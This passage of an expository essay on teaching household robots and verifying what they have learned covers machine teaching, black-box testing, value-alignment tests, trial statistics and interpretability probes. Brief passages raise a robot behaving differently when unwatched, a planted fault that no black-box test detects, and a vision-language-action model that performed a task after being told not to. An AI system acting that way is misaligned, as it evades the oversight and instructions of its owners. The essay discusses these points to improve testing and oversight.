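where v_max is its top speed and p is the probability it gave to its prediction. A robot that was 50% sure would turn at half speed.

Seventeen students taught a PR2, a robot with two arms and a movable head, without being told what its gaze meant. Nine realised it was related to what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed. Only the nine who understood the gaze taught the robot better with it than without it. Everyone taught without the signal first, so practice may explain some of their improvement, but the other eight had the same practice and did not improve. An owner would probably benefit more from such a signal if the manual explained it.

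**A preview of the robot's plan** can be more explicit. In an online version of the experiment, 87 people taught a virtual character that previewed each choice by moving to the bin it thought was correct and announcing its guess. The character had to learn to put objects near the bins in the closest bin and objects further out in the bin of the same shape. Some characters began with a strong bias towards the closest bin. Their previews revealed this bias, people gave more examples of the outer objects, and the characters sorted more accurately.

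Other characters could not represent shape at all. With previews, people gave these characters more examples, and the characters ended up performing worse than without previews. But people estimated more accurately what the characters had learned. For an owner, finding out that the robot cannot learn a rule may be more useful than a few points of accuracy.

A preview shows the expected action in only one situation, and the robot may still fail to carry it out. For example, NEO's world model could generate a video of a cup arriving safely in the sink, but the real arm could still knock over the medicine box.

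A robot's questions show its teacher where it is uncertain. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) proposes a robot that also estimates what the teacher believes about it. During a lesson about cups, the robot could interrupt to tell the teacher that it understands cups but is unsure about boxes. It could also ask whether it has interpreted an action correctly, or point out that she has misunderstood its question. Woodward and Wood did not test the idea, and they acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers of belief about belief and with how far ahead the robot plans.

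A robot can only ask about possibilities its program considers. If all its candidate rules concern colour, it will never ask whether boxes are special, and the owner may mistake its silence for understanding. Huang and colleagues add that people can become frustrated and lose interest when a robot's questions take control of the lesson from them.

**Spoken explanations** are the easiest signal to understand but can be the hardest to check. Whichever method it used, Ayub and colleagues' robot announced in the same words that it had saved each object and was learning. The announcement was accurate about the saved picture, but a student could easily have taken it to mean that the robot would recognise the object the following week.

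A robot that runs a vision-language-action model could also give reasons, but they may not match its movements. Xing and colleagues saw such models reach for a Coke can instead of a spoon. The models had failed to follow an instruction and were not explaining their actions, but the failure shows that a model's fluency with words does not guarantee that the words control the arm.

The owner can check an explanation by changing what it refers to. Suppose the robot says it is leaving a box because it contains medicine. She replaces the box with a biscuit box, which the robot should clear. If the robot correctly calls it a biscuit box but still leaves it, medicine was not the whole reason. If the robot clears it, the explanation has passed one test, but the robot might still be relying on the box's label or colour.

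### How few lessons could be enough

Once the owner has an idea of what the robot has misunderstood, she has to choose a lesson that will correct it. The theory of machine teaching asks how few examples a perfect teacher would need. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) sets out the standard definition, which comes from Goldman and Kearns. Let H be the set of rules the learner could adopt. A set of examples S is a teaching set for a rule h if h is the only rule in H that fits all of S. The teaching dimension is

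TD(H) = max over h in H of (size of the smallest teaching set for h)

In the earlier example of three possible rules for the medicine box, the two wrong rules would both have the robot take the blue box on the right. Leaving that box where it is rules out both, so it is a teaching set by itself.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to clear everything in front of a certain line across the table and leave everything behind it. The robot divides the depth of the table into 1,023 strips. The line can lie between any two neighbouring strips or at either end, which makes 1,024 possible rules. If the owner knows that the robot considers exactly these rules, she needs at most two examples. She clears a cup from the strip just in front of the line and leaves one in the strip just behind it. If she instead chose strips at random, without repeating any, she would need about 683 examples on average to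 cover both of those strips.

If the robot chooses the questions, it can't go straight to those two strips because it doesn't know where the line is. It can ask about the middle strip, and the owner's answer rules out half of the possible lines. Each further question halves the rest, so only one remains after ten questions, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The robot needs more examples than it would with the perfect teacher, but the owner no longer has to know which rules it is considering.

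The two-example lesson depends heavily on that knowledge. If the robot could also learn any irregular pattern of strips to clear and leave, two examples would establish what to do with only two strips, and she would have to demonstrate all 1,023.

The classic theory also describes a simpler learner than most present-day robots. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the theory assumes a learner that tracks every rule consistent with the examples, usually from a finite or countable set. Modern programs typically choose one rule from a continuous range by minimising error. The number of examples they require depends on how they choose, and on whether the teacher needs them to learn exactly the right internal numbers or only the right behaviour, which is enough for a robot's owner.

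### When the teacher does not know the possible rules

In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher who knows the right answers but not the set of rules the learner might adopt. They first considered a teacher who prepares all the examples in advance and never checks what the learner has learned from them.

Three cups and three boxes can illustrate their argument. Suppose the robot measures height, roundness and shine on scales where all cups score above zero and all boxes below. The cups score (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the boxes have the same numbers with minus signs. The robot separates cups from boxes by a cut-off on just one of the three scales.

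If the owner knows that the robot uses height, she needs to show it only two examples, the cup with a height score of 1 and the box with a height score of −1. If she doesn't know which measurement it uses, she has to show all six objects. Suppose she leaves out the cup with a height score of 1. A robot that uses height would then see only cups with a height score of 2, and it might put the cut-off at 1.5 and treat the missing cup as a box. The same argument applies to every other object. With k measurements, she would need 2k examples instead of two.

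Another of their constructions resembles a prohibition. Suppose the right rule is never to touch the medicine box, and each wrong rule makes an exception in exactly one situation. There are 1,000 situations in ten groups of 100, and this particular robot can have an exception in only one of the groups. An owner who knew which group it was would need 100 examples, one for each possible exception, while an owner who didn't know would need all 1,000. A ban can therefore take many examples to teach even with full knowledge of the robot, because an example in one situation doesn't rule out an exception in another.

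The owner can recover much of the loss by watching the robot and correcting each exception she finds. She would still have to find the exceptions, but she would need at most 100 corrections, because the robot could err only in its own group.

Dasgupta and colleagues also give a general method, in which the teacher tests the learner on every situation after each round of lessons. Each of the n situations starts with a weight of 1/n. The teacher doubles the weights of the situations the learner gets wrong until those weights add up to at least 1. Whenever a weight passes a threshold, drawn at random beforehand, that situation becomes a lesson. Repeated mistakes are therefore the most likely to become lessons. With probability at least 1 − δ the method ends successfully within about t · log₂(2n) rounds, and the expected number of lessons is at most

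(1 + t · log₂(2n)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

where t is the number of lessons that a teacher with full knowledge would need and N is the number of rules the learner could adopt. The teacher doesn't have to know the rules, but she does need an upper limit on how many there are.

For the line on the table, t is 2, n is 1,023 and N is 1,024. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 212 lessons, far more than two but far fewer than 1,023. Testing takes much more work than teaching. With 1,023 tests in each of up to 22 rounds, the owner might have to run about 22,500 tests, which would take 375 hours at one minute each. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who doesn't know the rules cannot avoid testing every situation. A program can test them all on a simulated learner, but an owner with a real table has to choose which ones to test.

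The teacher would learn more from each test if the robot could signal doubt. Dasgupta and colleagues also consider a learner that answers "?" whenever the rules it still considers possible give different answers. When this learner answers correctly, all of those rules agree on the answer, whereas an ordinary learner's correct answer may be luck. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching (2018)* also has the teacher give the learner "exams", in a setting where the two represent examples differently. It proves that teaching this way can make learning faster than passive training.

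### Lessons that the robot asks for

Robots can also request whole demonstrations. In many existing methods, the robot asks for help wherever it is uncertain, so the teacher has to switch between unrelated situations, which tires her and can lead to worse demonstrations. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) instead arranged the requests from easy to hard.

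Their program begins with one complete demonstration and works backwards from its end. If the task is to push a cube to a goal, the robot first practises with the cube close to the goal, then further and further away. Before each round, it tries the available starting areas and gives priority to those where it succeeds only sometimes, then to those where it always fails, and last to those it has mastered. At intervals, it asks the teacher for a demonstration from a new position at about the same distance from the goal as the current stage.

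In four simulated tasks, this method reached a higher final success rate than three other ways of learning from demonstrations, and it needed less practice. In a study with 26 people, Hou and colleagues also compared it with another method that requests demonstrations. Their method took less of the teachers' time and led to fewer failed demonstrations. The people it had guided also taught better afterwards, including in situations they had not seen before, apparently because they had learned something from the requests about how to choose examples.

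The method must be able to put the robot and the objects into a chosen starting position, which is easy in a simulator. At home, the owner would have to do it by hand, perhaps placing a cup first beside the sink and later at the far end of the table. The robot's requests for lessons also depend on how the designer defines success. In the reaching tasks, the robot lost 1,000 points for touching an obstacle, so it had a reason to practise avoiding obstacles. A household robot with no penalty for pushing the medicine box aside might never ask for a lesson about it.

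A teacher also has to decide when to stop teaching. In *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021), she stops when she is confident that the robot can work alone. She first controls the robot completely, in the place where people will use it, and forms an idea of its policy as it takes over. A psychologist taught an educational robot this way during sessions with 25 children, and a fitness instructor taught a robot coach. Both robots then worked successfully on their own.

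Teaching on site exposes the robot to situations the teacher would not have thought to arrange. Her confidence is a weaker guide to when to stop, because it comes from the same impressions that misled Vollmer's tutors. Winkle and colleagues let her resume teaching at any time, so stopping too early usually does little harm. It could do much more if the owner goes out and leaves the robot alone with the medicine box.

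## Testing a learned behaviour without seeing inside

Before the household robot's owner leaves it alone with the medicine box, she needs better evidence than her impression of how its lessons went. A black-box test, which uses only the robot's inputs and outputs, can provide some. She would state the claim she wants to test, choose the situations, run the trials, and work out from the results how often the robot might still fail.

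A teacher needs a more specific claim to test than "the robot has learned to leave the medicine box alone". She could test whether the robot moves the box less than once in every hundred times that someone in this house asks it to clear the table after a meal and then leaves the room. She should decide in advance whether a one-centimetre nudge counts as moving the box, because it is easy to be lenient after watching a near miss.

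Some testers choose to work from outside even when they have access to a system's internal structure. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) point out in *Black Box Checking* that using this structure can bias the tests. For example, a tester who knows that the robot has a special program for recognising boxes might test that program thoroughly and forget the reflex that opens the gripper.

### What no finite test can prove

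No test can show an owner that a robot will never do something. Edward Moore proved a result of this kind in 1956 for finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed list of internal states, and its current state and next input together determine its output and next state. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have produced the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart.

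Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that the rules a tester works out from observed behaviour may be only part of the rules of a larger machine. If the robot leaves the medicine box alone in 300 trials, it could still have a hidden counter that makes it take the box on the 301st. Observations can establish only a minimum number of states for a machine.

Fields also concludes that no finite record can prove all the observations came from the same system. His example is a Geiger counter that typically shows the same reading for a cobalt source one metre away and a stronger caesium source two metres away. If the manufacturer changed the robot's software between Monday's trials and Tuesday's, the owner's notes might look the same on both days. Despite both results, she can still assume that she is testing one robot with simple rules, as long as she treats this as a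 hypothesis that later behaviour could refute.

### Checking a machine of known size

A limit on the number of states makes certainty possible again. Peled and colleagues assume that the tester knows all p possible inputs and an upper bound n on the number of states. The machine must be deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always has the same effect. The tester must also be able to reset the machine to its starting state at any time.

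Under these conditions, two machines that behave differently will respond differently to some input sequence of at most 2n − 1 steps. The tester can therefore identify the machine by trying all p^(2n−1) sequences of that length. She can then check the resulting model for the fault she is worried about.

A machine that Peled and colleagues call a combination lock shows why testing can take so long. In each state, one input moves the machine a step closer to the fault, and any other input sends it back to the start. For example, ten different things might happen at the table at each step, such as someone setting down a cup or switching on the lamp, and the robot might take the medicine box only after one particular sequence of six. A machine with this fault needs only seven states, but identifying it completely would take 10¹³ test sequences, or about 19 million years at one minute per sequence.

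Looking only for the fault is much faster, but there are still 10⁶ = 1,000,000 candidate runs. At ten seconds per input, each run of six takes a minute, so trying them all separately would take about 1.9 years of continuous testing. Overlapping the runs might save some time, but Peled and colleagues prove that the saving is limited. A tester who gives the machine fewer than a million inputs must have left out at least one run of six, and a lock with that combination would have behaved exactly like a machine without the fault. A million inputs would take 116 days.

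Anyone who already knew which combination triggers the fault could demonstrate it in a minute. The owner may therefore learn more from another family's report of what happened just before their robot misbehaved than from months of her own trials.

Peled and colleagues also describe a method that often finds faults sooner:

1. The program builds a small model of the machine from its responses so far and checks whether the model allows the forbidden behaviour.
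2. If it does, the program tries that behaviour on the real machine. This either exposes a real fault or shows that the model is wrong, in which case the program corrects the model and starts again.
3. If the model does not allow the forbidden behaviour, the program compares the model with the machine, assuming more and more states until it reaches the bound n.

If the machine has l states and contains a fault, the search time is exponential in l rather than in the owner's bound n, which may be much larger. Ruling out a fault takes longer, because the final comparison takes time proportional to p^(n−l+1), where p is the number of possible inputs. With ten inputs, each unnecessary state in the owner's bound makes that comparison take ten times as long.

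Combination locks are the worst case. Peled and colleagues report that for almost all machines with randomly chosen rules, the time needed to find an existing error grows only polynomially with the machine's size. A taught robot may be harder to test than a random machine, because a teacher often wants behaviour to depend on a particular sequence of events. For example, SAIL's trainers taught it to carry out a chain of actions after a single command.

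According to Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, engineers have found bugs in implementations of major network protocols by combining model learning, testing and model checking. They add that most applications check only the final model for forbidden behaviour, instead of every intermediate model as Peled and colleagues proposed.

A household robot has far more possible states than the lock. SAIL's main computer had 512 MB of working memory, about 4.3 billion bits, which allows up to 2^(4.3 billion) states, not counting its disks. Peled and colleagues suggest that n need only reflect the part of the system that affects the property being tested. An engineer may be able to estimate that for a telephone switch, but with a learned network it is hard to tell how much of the memory affects what the robot does with a medicine box.

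### When the robot learns from the test

A learning robot may change with every trial, so a tester may never examine it in the same state twice. SAIL's value system included habituation, which changed its response to certain sights as it interacted with its trainers. Such a robot might reach for an unfamiliar box on the first trial and ignore it from the fifth trial onwards. If it is meant to leave boxes alone, its average over 100 trials would look excellent, but its owner mainly wants to know how it will behave on the first evening with a new box. Weng and Zhang also required SAIL's training and testing to run in the same mode, so there was no separate test mode in which its memory stayed fixed.

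Putting the cups back and returning the robot to its charger does not restore the robot's memory to its state before the trial. To do that, someone has to copy the memory before the trial and load the copy afterwards. Weng's closed-skull condition rules this out, and a manufacturer may refuse the tester permission. Alternatively, the manufacturer could load the copy into a second robot of the same model and test that one, leaving the owner's robot unchanged.

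Peled and colleagues left open how to do black-box checking without a reliable reset. Some methods for identifying machines don't need a reset and instead use input sequences whose outputs show which state the machine has reached. These methods work for a machine of limited size that can return to its earlier states, but a robot that keeps learning may never be in the same state twice.

A switch that stops learning during the test would be a simpler remedy. All the trials would then test the same policy, and the result would apply until learning resumed. If the robot had a short-term memory of the last few minutes, the tester would still have to restart it between trials.

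### Choosing situations that matter

Since the owner cannot try everything, she has to choose her situations well. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, suggest concentrating on situations in which the robot's choice of action makes a large difference. They call a situation s critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where Q is the robot's estimate of an action's value, the maximum and average cover all available actions, and t is a threshold. With the values from the COACH example, 10 for leaving the medicine box, 5 for nudging it and 0 for grabbing it, the difference is 10 − 5 = 5. If the robot is choosing which of three cups to clear first, and the values are 10, 9.5 and 9, the difference is only 0.5. With a threshold of 2, the choice about the box is critical and the choice of cup is not.

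The method can also use the policy's action probabilities, treating a situation as critical when a few actions have most of the probability. This works only if training has encouraged the robot to act randomly when its choice matters little. If the robot always picked the same action in a given situation, the method would classify every situation as critical.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on 60 people with two simulated cars. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once in 700 time steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once in 640. If the time steps were independent, a tester would need roughly 1.3 million per car to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But the less trained car failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle.

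Each participant saw either ten critical situations for each car, a one-minute recording of its driving, or its actions in random situations. The researchers then asked participants when they would take over the controls. Only those who had seen the critical situations chose to take over significantly more often from the worse car (p = 0.001). They also tended to report more trust in the better car, but this difference was not statistically significant.

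An earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong was less encouraging. Participants clearly lost trust when they saw the robot make the wrong move in a critical situation, but not when an important situation was missing from the set. This is a serious weakness for the owner, because a robot that does not identify the medicine box as important would leave it out of its list. Almost half the people who had seen only correct behaviour still took over in a critical situation that the robot could handle.

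Huang and colleagues say their method suits black-box policies because it needs only the program's outputs. However, those outputs are action probabilities or value estimates, while an owner sees only what the arm does. In the driving experiment, they also used the network's last hidden layer to group similar situations. An owner could instead list the situations that are critical to her, such as a cup touching the medicine box, and see what the robot does in them.

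### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how short such a test could be. They want something like a driving test, a small set of questions that separates robots that share the tester's values from those that do not. A robot is ε-value aligned if, in every situation s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

where V*(s) is the best result possible from that situation by the tester's own standards, and V^π(s) is the result the robot's policy π would achieve. With ε = 0, the robot must do as well as possible from everywhere.

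Watching a finite number of actions cannot establish exact alignment, even if the number of possible situations is finite. If each question on a ten-question test offers four actions and only one is correct, a robot that chooses at random will pass about once in a million attempts. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such questions rules out passing by chance.

A few questions about which of two courses of action the robot prefers can be enough to test its behaviour. This assumes that the robot always picks the actions that are best according to some reward function, and that both its reward and the tester's are weighted sums of the same known features.

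Suppose the household robot's reward is

reward = w_c × (cups cleared) + w_b × (times it moves the medicine box)

The owner first asks the robot whether it would rather clear one cup or none, leaving the box alone either way. If it prefers to clear the cup, w_c is positive. She then asks whether it would rather clear five cups and move the box once, or do neither. If it prefers to do neither, 5w_c + w_b is negative. These two answers show that this robot can gain nothing by moving the box on any table with up to five cups.

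The conclusion depends on the list of features. If the robot's preferences also depended on whether anyone was watching when it moved the box, her two questions would not reveal this, because she didn't know to ask about it. The robot must also have a way to report its preferences, and its answers must come from the same values that control its arm. The second condition is no more certain here than it is for spoken explanations.

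Brown and colleagues also tried tests that check only what action the robot would take. In simulated grid worlds, a test built from the tester's own critical situations needed many questions because several checked the same thing. Another test, which used machine teaching to choose informative sequences, was nearly always accurate with fewer questions.

A later experiment used a driving simulator, where the tester could not write down a reward function, so a program had to infer it from her preferences. With a simulated tester, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences the tester had expressed. In a small pilot with preferences from real people, the test classified 72% of robots correctly.

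### Scenes that differ in one respect

A tester can use contrast scenes without a theory of the robot's values. She prepares two scenes that differ in one respect and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes when it should. Swapping the medicine box for a biscuit box, as in the earlier check on the robot's explanation, should change its behaviour, while moving the medicine box to the other side of the table should not. She should count a pair as a success only if the robot handles both scenes correctly. A robot that leaves every box alone would get half of the medicine-and-biscuit scenes right but none of those pairs.

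Changing one condition at a time can miss a fault that requires two conditions together, such as lamplight and an empty room. Six features with two possible values each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but the six scenes below include every combination of values for any two features.

| Scene | Side of table | Owner | Light | Under the box | Nearest cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Present | Daylight | Tray | Touching the box | Familiar |
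| 2 | Left | Present | Daylight | Bare table | Far from the box | New |
| 3 | Left | Away | Lamp | Tray | Touching the box | New |
| 4 | Right | Present | Lamp | Tray | Far from the box | Familiar |
| 5 | Right | Away | Daylight | Bare table | Touching the box | Familiar |
| 6 | Right | Away | Lamp | Bare table | Far from the box | New |

Looking for faults this way takes relatively few tests, but it could miss a fault that depends on three features, or on something she left out of the table, such as the time of day. A malicious designer can also plant a fault that no practical black-box test will find.

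### How many trials are enough

Once the owner has chosen her situations, she has to decide how many trials to run. If the robot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

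| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at two minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

To support her claim that the robot fails less than once in 100 times, the owner therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, which she could run over a few weekends. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To show that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 times, she would need 1,000 hours of testing, or 25 working weeks of 40 hours.

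A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. SAIL moved its arm left correctly in nine of ten tests, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 60% to 98%. It raised its arm correctly in all ten tests, but at the confidence level used in the table, this shows only that it would fail less than about 26% of the time.

These figures assume that each trial is drawn independently at random from the situations the owner cares about. If she used ten table layouts 30 times each, and the robot's success depended entirely on the layout, she would have ten independent results, not 300. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 26% instead of 1%.

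Leaving out a type of situation is worse, because more trials cannot make up for it. If q is the share of real evenings that her tests do not represent, and b is the upper bound from her trials, the overall failure rate could be as high as

(1 − q) × b + q

Suppose the medicine box is open one evening in twenty, but she always tests with it closed. With q = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%. More trials with the box closed cannot bring it below 5%.

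She can also get a tighter bound from 300 trials if she is confident that the robot can only go wrong when a cup touches the box. She can then run all of them in that situation. If it happens on one evening in twenty, a 1% bound on the failure rate there means a bound of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, over all evenings. But if the robot can also go wrong in other situations, the 0.05% bound is not valid.

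### Trial counts and comparisons in recent studies

Several robot studies from 2026 ran between 30 and 100 trials for each result or task, which is often enough to detect a large improvement. For example, the gap between active and passive guidance in Fukushima and Tani's experiment is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same is true of CARE's improvement of 19 percentage points, which has a margin of error of about seven points either way if each version had the full 400 trials.

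PathTime-VLA's one extra success in 60 attempts is not evidence of greater reliability, because the two results are compatible with success rates of 86–98% and 89–99%, which largely overlap. Even the 30 out of 30 in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* leaves some doubt, since a robot that fails on average once in eleven attempts would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

A blind comparison would make small differences easier to trust. Suppose the owner wants to know whether this week's version of the robot is better than last week's, and the manufacturer has kept copies of both. For each trial, one person picks the version at random, and another lays the table and judges the result without knowing which version is running. If she knew, she might put the cups in slightly easier positions for the version she expects to do better, or overlook a nudge.

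Running both versions on the same scenes also helps, because the teacher can then set aside the scenes on which they do equally well or badly, which don't show which version is better. If the versions differ on 12 scenes, the new one might do better on 10 of them. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

Continuing to test until the result looks good also makes the test less reliable. Suppose the owner plans 300 trials and sees one failure. She could continue to 474 trials, where a single failure would normally still support a bound of 1% on the failure rate. But this gives the robot a second chance to pass, so a robot that really fails 1% of the time would pass about 7.5% of the time, rather than 5%.

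A sequential test avoids this by fixing the rules for stopping before the first trial. Abraham Wald developed a standard version in the 1940s. The owner could use it to compare an unacceptable failure rate of 5% with an acceptable one of 1%. She starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 after each success and by 0.05/0.01 = 5 after each failure. She rejects the robot if the score reaches 19 and accepts it if the score falls to 1/19. She then has roughly a 5% chance of rejecting a robot that fails 1% of the time, and roughly the same chance of accepting one that fails 5% of the time.

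If the robot never failed, she could accept it after 72 trials, which would take less than two and a half hours. Two failures in the first eight trials would be enough to reject it. Each failure that does not end the test adds about 39 to the number of successes she needs to accept the robot.

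## What access to the inside adds

After 72 faultless trials, the household robot's owner may be satisfied that it seldom moves the medicine box, but she still won't know why it leaves the box alone. Failures can be just as hard to explain. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An onlooker cannot tell whether the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong or the policy triggered the grip too early, and a teacher would need a different lesson for each fault.

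A tester may also have the learning program and a record of what the robot has experienced, which is a level of access between watching the robot and reading its network.

| What the tester can examine | A question this can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often does the robot move the box in the situations tested? | Why it does so, and what it would do elsewhere |
| The learning program and a record of the robot's experience | Which lesson gave the robot a bad habit? | What the stored numbers mean |
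| The learned representation | Had the network registered the box when the arm reached for it? | How often the robot will fail at home |

Trials are still necessary, because only they measure a failure rate.

### Rerunning the robot's lessons

Suppose the household robot starts avoiding trays after a lesson on Tuesday. Someone with its learning program and a full record of what it sensed and did could train two copies from its original state, one on the whole record and one on the record without Tuesday's lesson. If only the first copy avoids trays, the lesson is probably the cause. The owner could not find this out by watching her robot, because she cannot see how it would have behaved without the lesson.

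Weng's programs discard each observation after learning from it, so they leave no record of it. A separate recorder could keep one without breaking his closed-skull rule, because it would store only what passes through the sensors and effectors. The recorder would also need the robot's starting state and any random numbers the program used.

The rerun is limited because the robot's actions usually change the scene, so the next camera image does not exist until the robot has acted. Weng (2018) makes this point in another context in *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes*. Without Tuesday's lesson, the robot would have acted differently on Wednesday, so Wednesday's recording no longer fits the copy. The rerun is therefore weaker evidence when the omitted lesson lies further back.

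A training record can be useful even without rerunning the training. For example, Xing and colleagues' formula for the strength of a shortcut uses only the variety in the training data.

### Weng's Developmental Network theorems

Weng makes a much stronger claim about a design he calls the Developmental Network. If it is true, the owner could use a record of the teaching to work out exactly what her robot had learned.

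The claim concerns finite automata, the same finite-state machines that Moore studied. Each transition from one state to the next has the form

(qᵢ, σⱼ) → q_k

where qᵢ is the current state, σⱼ the input and q_k the next state. If the household robot were such a machine, "ready" and "cup" might lead to "reaching". In the network, a pattern z at the effectors represents the state, and a pattern x at the sensors represents the input. Hidden neurons lie between the two. Whenever the network meets a new pair (z, x), it adds a neuron that stores z as t and x as b. Later, each neuron compares what it has stored with the current pair:

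match = ṫ · ż + ḃ · ẋ

The dots above the letters mean that the network first scales each vector to length 1. Each of the two products is then at most 1, so a perfect match scores 2. Only the best-matching neuron fires, and its links to the effectors produce the next state.

*Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines* (Weng, 2015) states three theorems. The first is that the network learns any finite automaton immediately and without error, one observed transition at a time. The other two are that a trained network facing endless new cases in the real world, whether frozen or still learning, is optimal "in the sense of maximum likelihood". This means that it fits its past experience as well as its resources allow.

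Anyone can check the core of the first theorem by hand. When a stored pair appears again unchanged, its own neuron scores 2 and every other neuron scores less, so it fires. A new lesson adds a neuron without changing the old ones. With m states and n inputs, the network needs at most mn neurons.

Weng also requires the automaton to show its whole state as part of its actions, which would make testing far easier. Peled and colleagues' combination lock was hard to open because the tester could not see her progress. If she could, she would try the ten possible inputs at each step and continue from the one that moved the machine forward. Finding all six steps would take at most 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) = 210 inputs. At ten seconds each, that is 35 minutes instead of 116 days.

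### The theorems and a real camera

The error-free result holds for noise-free input and enough neurons, and a robot in a kitchen has neither. Its camera practically never produces the same image twice. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible forms. If a robot processed ten images a second, as SAIL did in the corridor, and treated each as new, it would use up 36,000 neurons an hour. Weng accepts that the network is no longer error-free once the neurons run out, and from then on he claims only the maximum-likelihood result, which does not limit how often the robot makes mistakes. For example, if a tray has always lain under the medicine box, a robot that avoids trays may fit its experience perfectly.

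The first theorem also covers only transitions that the network has observed. Suppose the robot's camera reduces each object to two numbers, with a cup giving (1, 0) and the medicine box (0, 1). The owner has taught the robot to take the cup and leave the medicine box. It then encounters a white box, which gives (0.8, 0.6). If the state is the same as in the lessons, the cup's neuron scores 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the medicine box's neuron scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so a frozen network takes the white box. Someone with the program, the record and the new image could calculate this in advance. The owner could not work this out from her list of lessons, because the result depends on how similar the camera's numbers are for the different objects.

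Two more conditions concern the teaching itself. First, it must be consistent. The automaton always responds to the same state and input in the same way, but an owner may let the robot move the box on cleaning day and scold it for doing the same the next evening. Second, everything that affects the robot's next move must be visible as action, including its memory that somebody has just switched on the lamp, and few robots meet this condition.

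It is unclear how well other researchers have examined the theorems. Weng alone wrote all the papers on them that Michigan State University lists, and he describes some of his proofs as sketches. The noise-free result is simple enough not to need outside confirmation. The claims about noisy input matter more for a physical robot, and someone other than the network's inventor should check them.

### Probes and sparse features

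With access to the learned representation, researchers can examine activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it runs. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the activations, such as whether the gripper is holding something. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a separate probe for each quantity at each layer of four robot policies, then tests it on the tenth of the data kept out of training.

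A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the policy may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that probes could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy in all five vision-language-action models they studied. Yet when they told one of these models, π0.5, not to do a simulated task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. The words did have some influence, since giving no instruction cut success from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene did not reveal the goal. But a probe showing that a robot has registered a prohibition would not assure its owner that the robot will obey it.

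A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder looks for the network's own units of meaning. One activation number usually mixes several quantities, so the autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector x from a large stock of directions, called features:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each uᵢ is a direction, and αᵢ, which is never negative, measures how strongly that feature is on. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

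‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so that each feature tends to stand for one thing.

Researchers disagree about whether these features have general meanings. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) distinguishes memorised features, which respond to a particular episode or object, from general ones, which respond to a phase such as grasping wherever it occurs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general. Ahmed and colleagues think this low share was partly due to the method, which averaged all the activations from one moment and relied on a person's judgement to name the features.

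The MIND method keeps the activations separate and names features by a fixed rule. A feature gets a name such as "gripper closing next" only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature fires, and if the feature fires in a large enough share of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then pass again on new episodes, where the concept must be true at least 90% of the time the feature fires. On OpenVLA, a widely used open model, some names held even on a task absent from MIND's data. Single neurons and random directions yielded no valid names there.

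Ahmed and colleagues test whether the policy uses a feature by fixing that feature at a high value while the simulated robot moves. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. On π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Turning up the feature for one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Someone steering a robot by its features could therefore turn up "away from the medicine box" and send the arm towards it.

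### From a reading to a diagnosis

MIND also watches the named features while the robot works and raises an alarm when their pattern differs from the pattern in successful attempts. Ahmed and colleagues measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher alarm score than a successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

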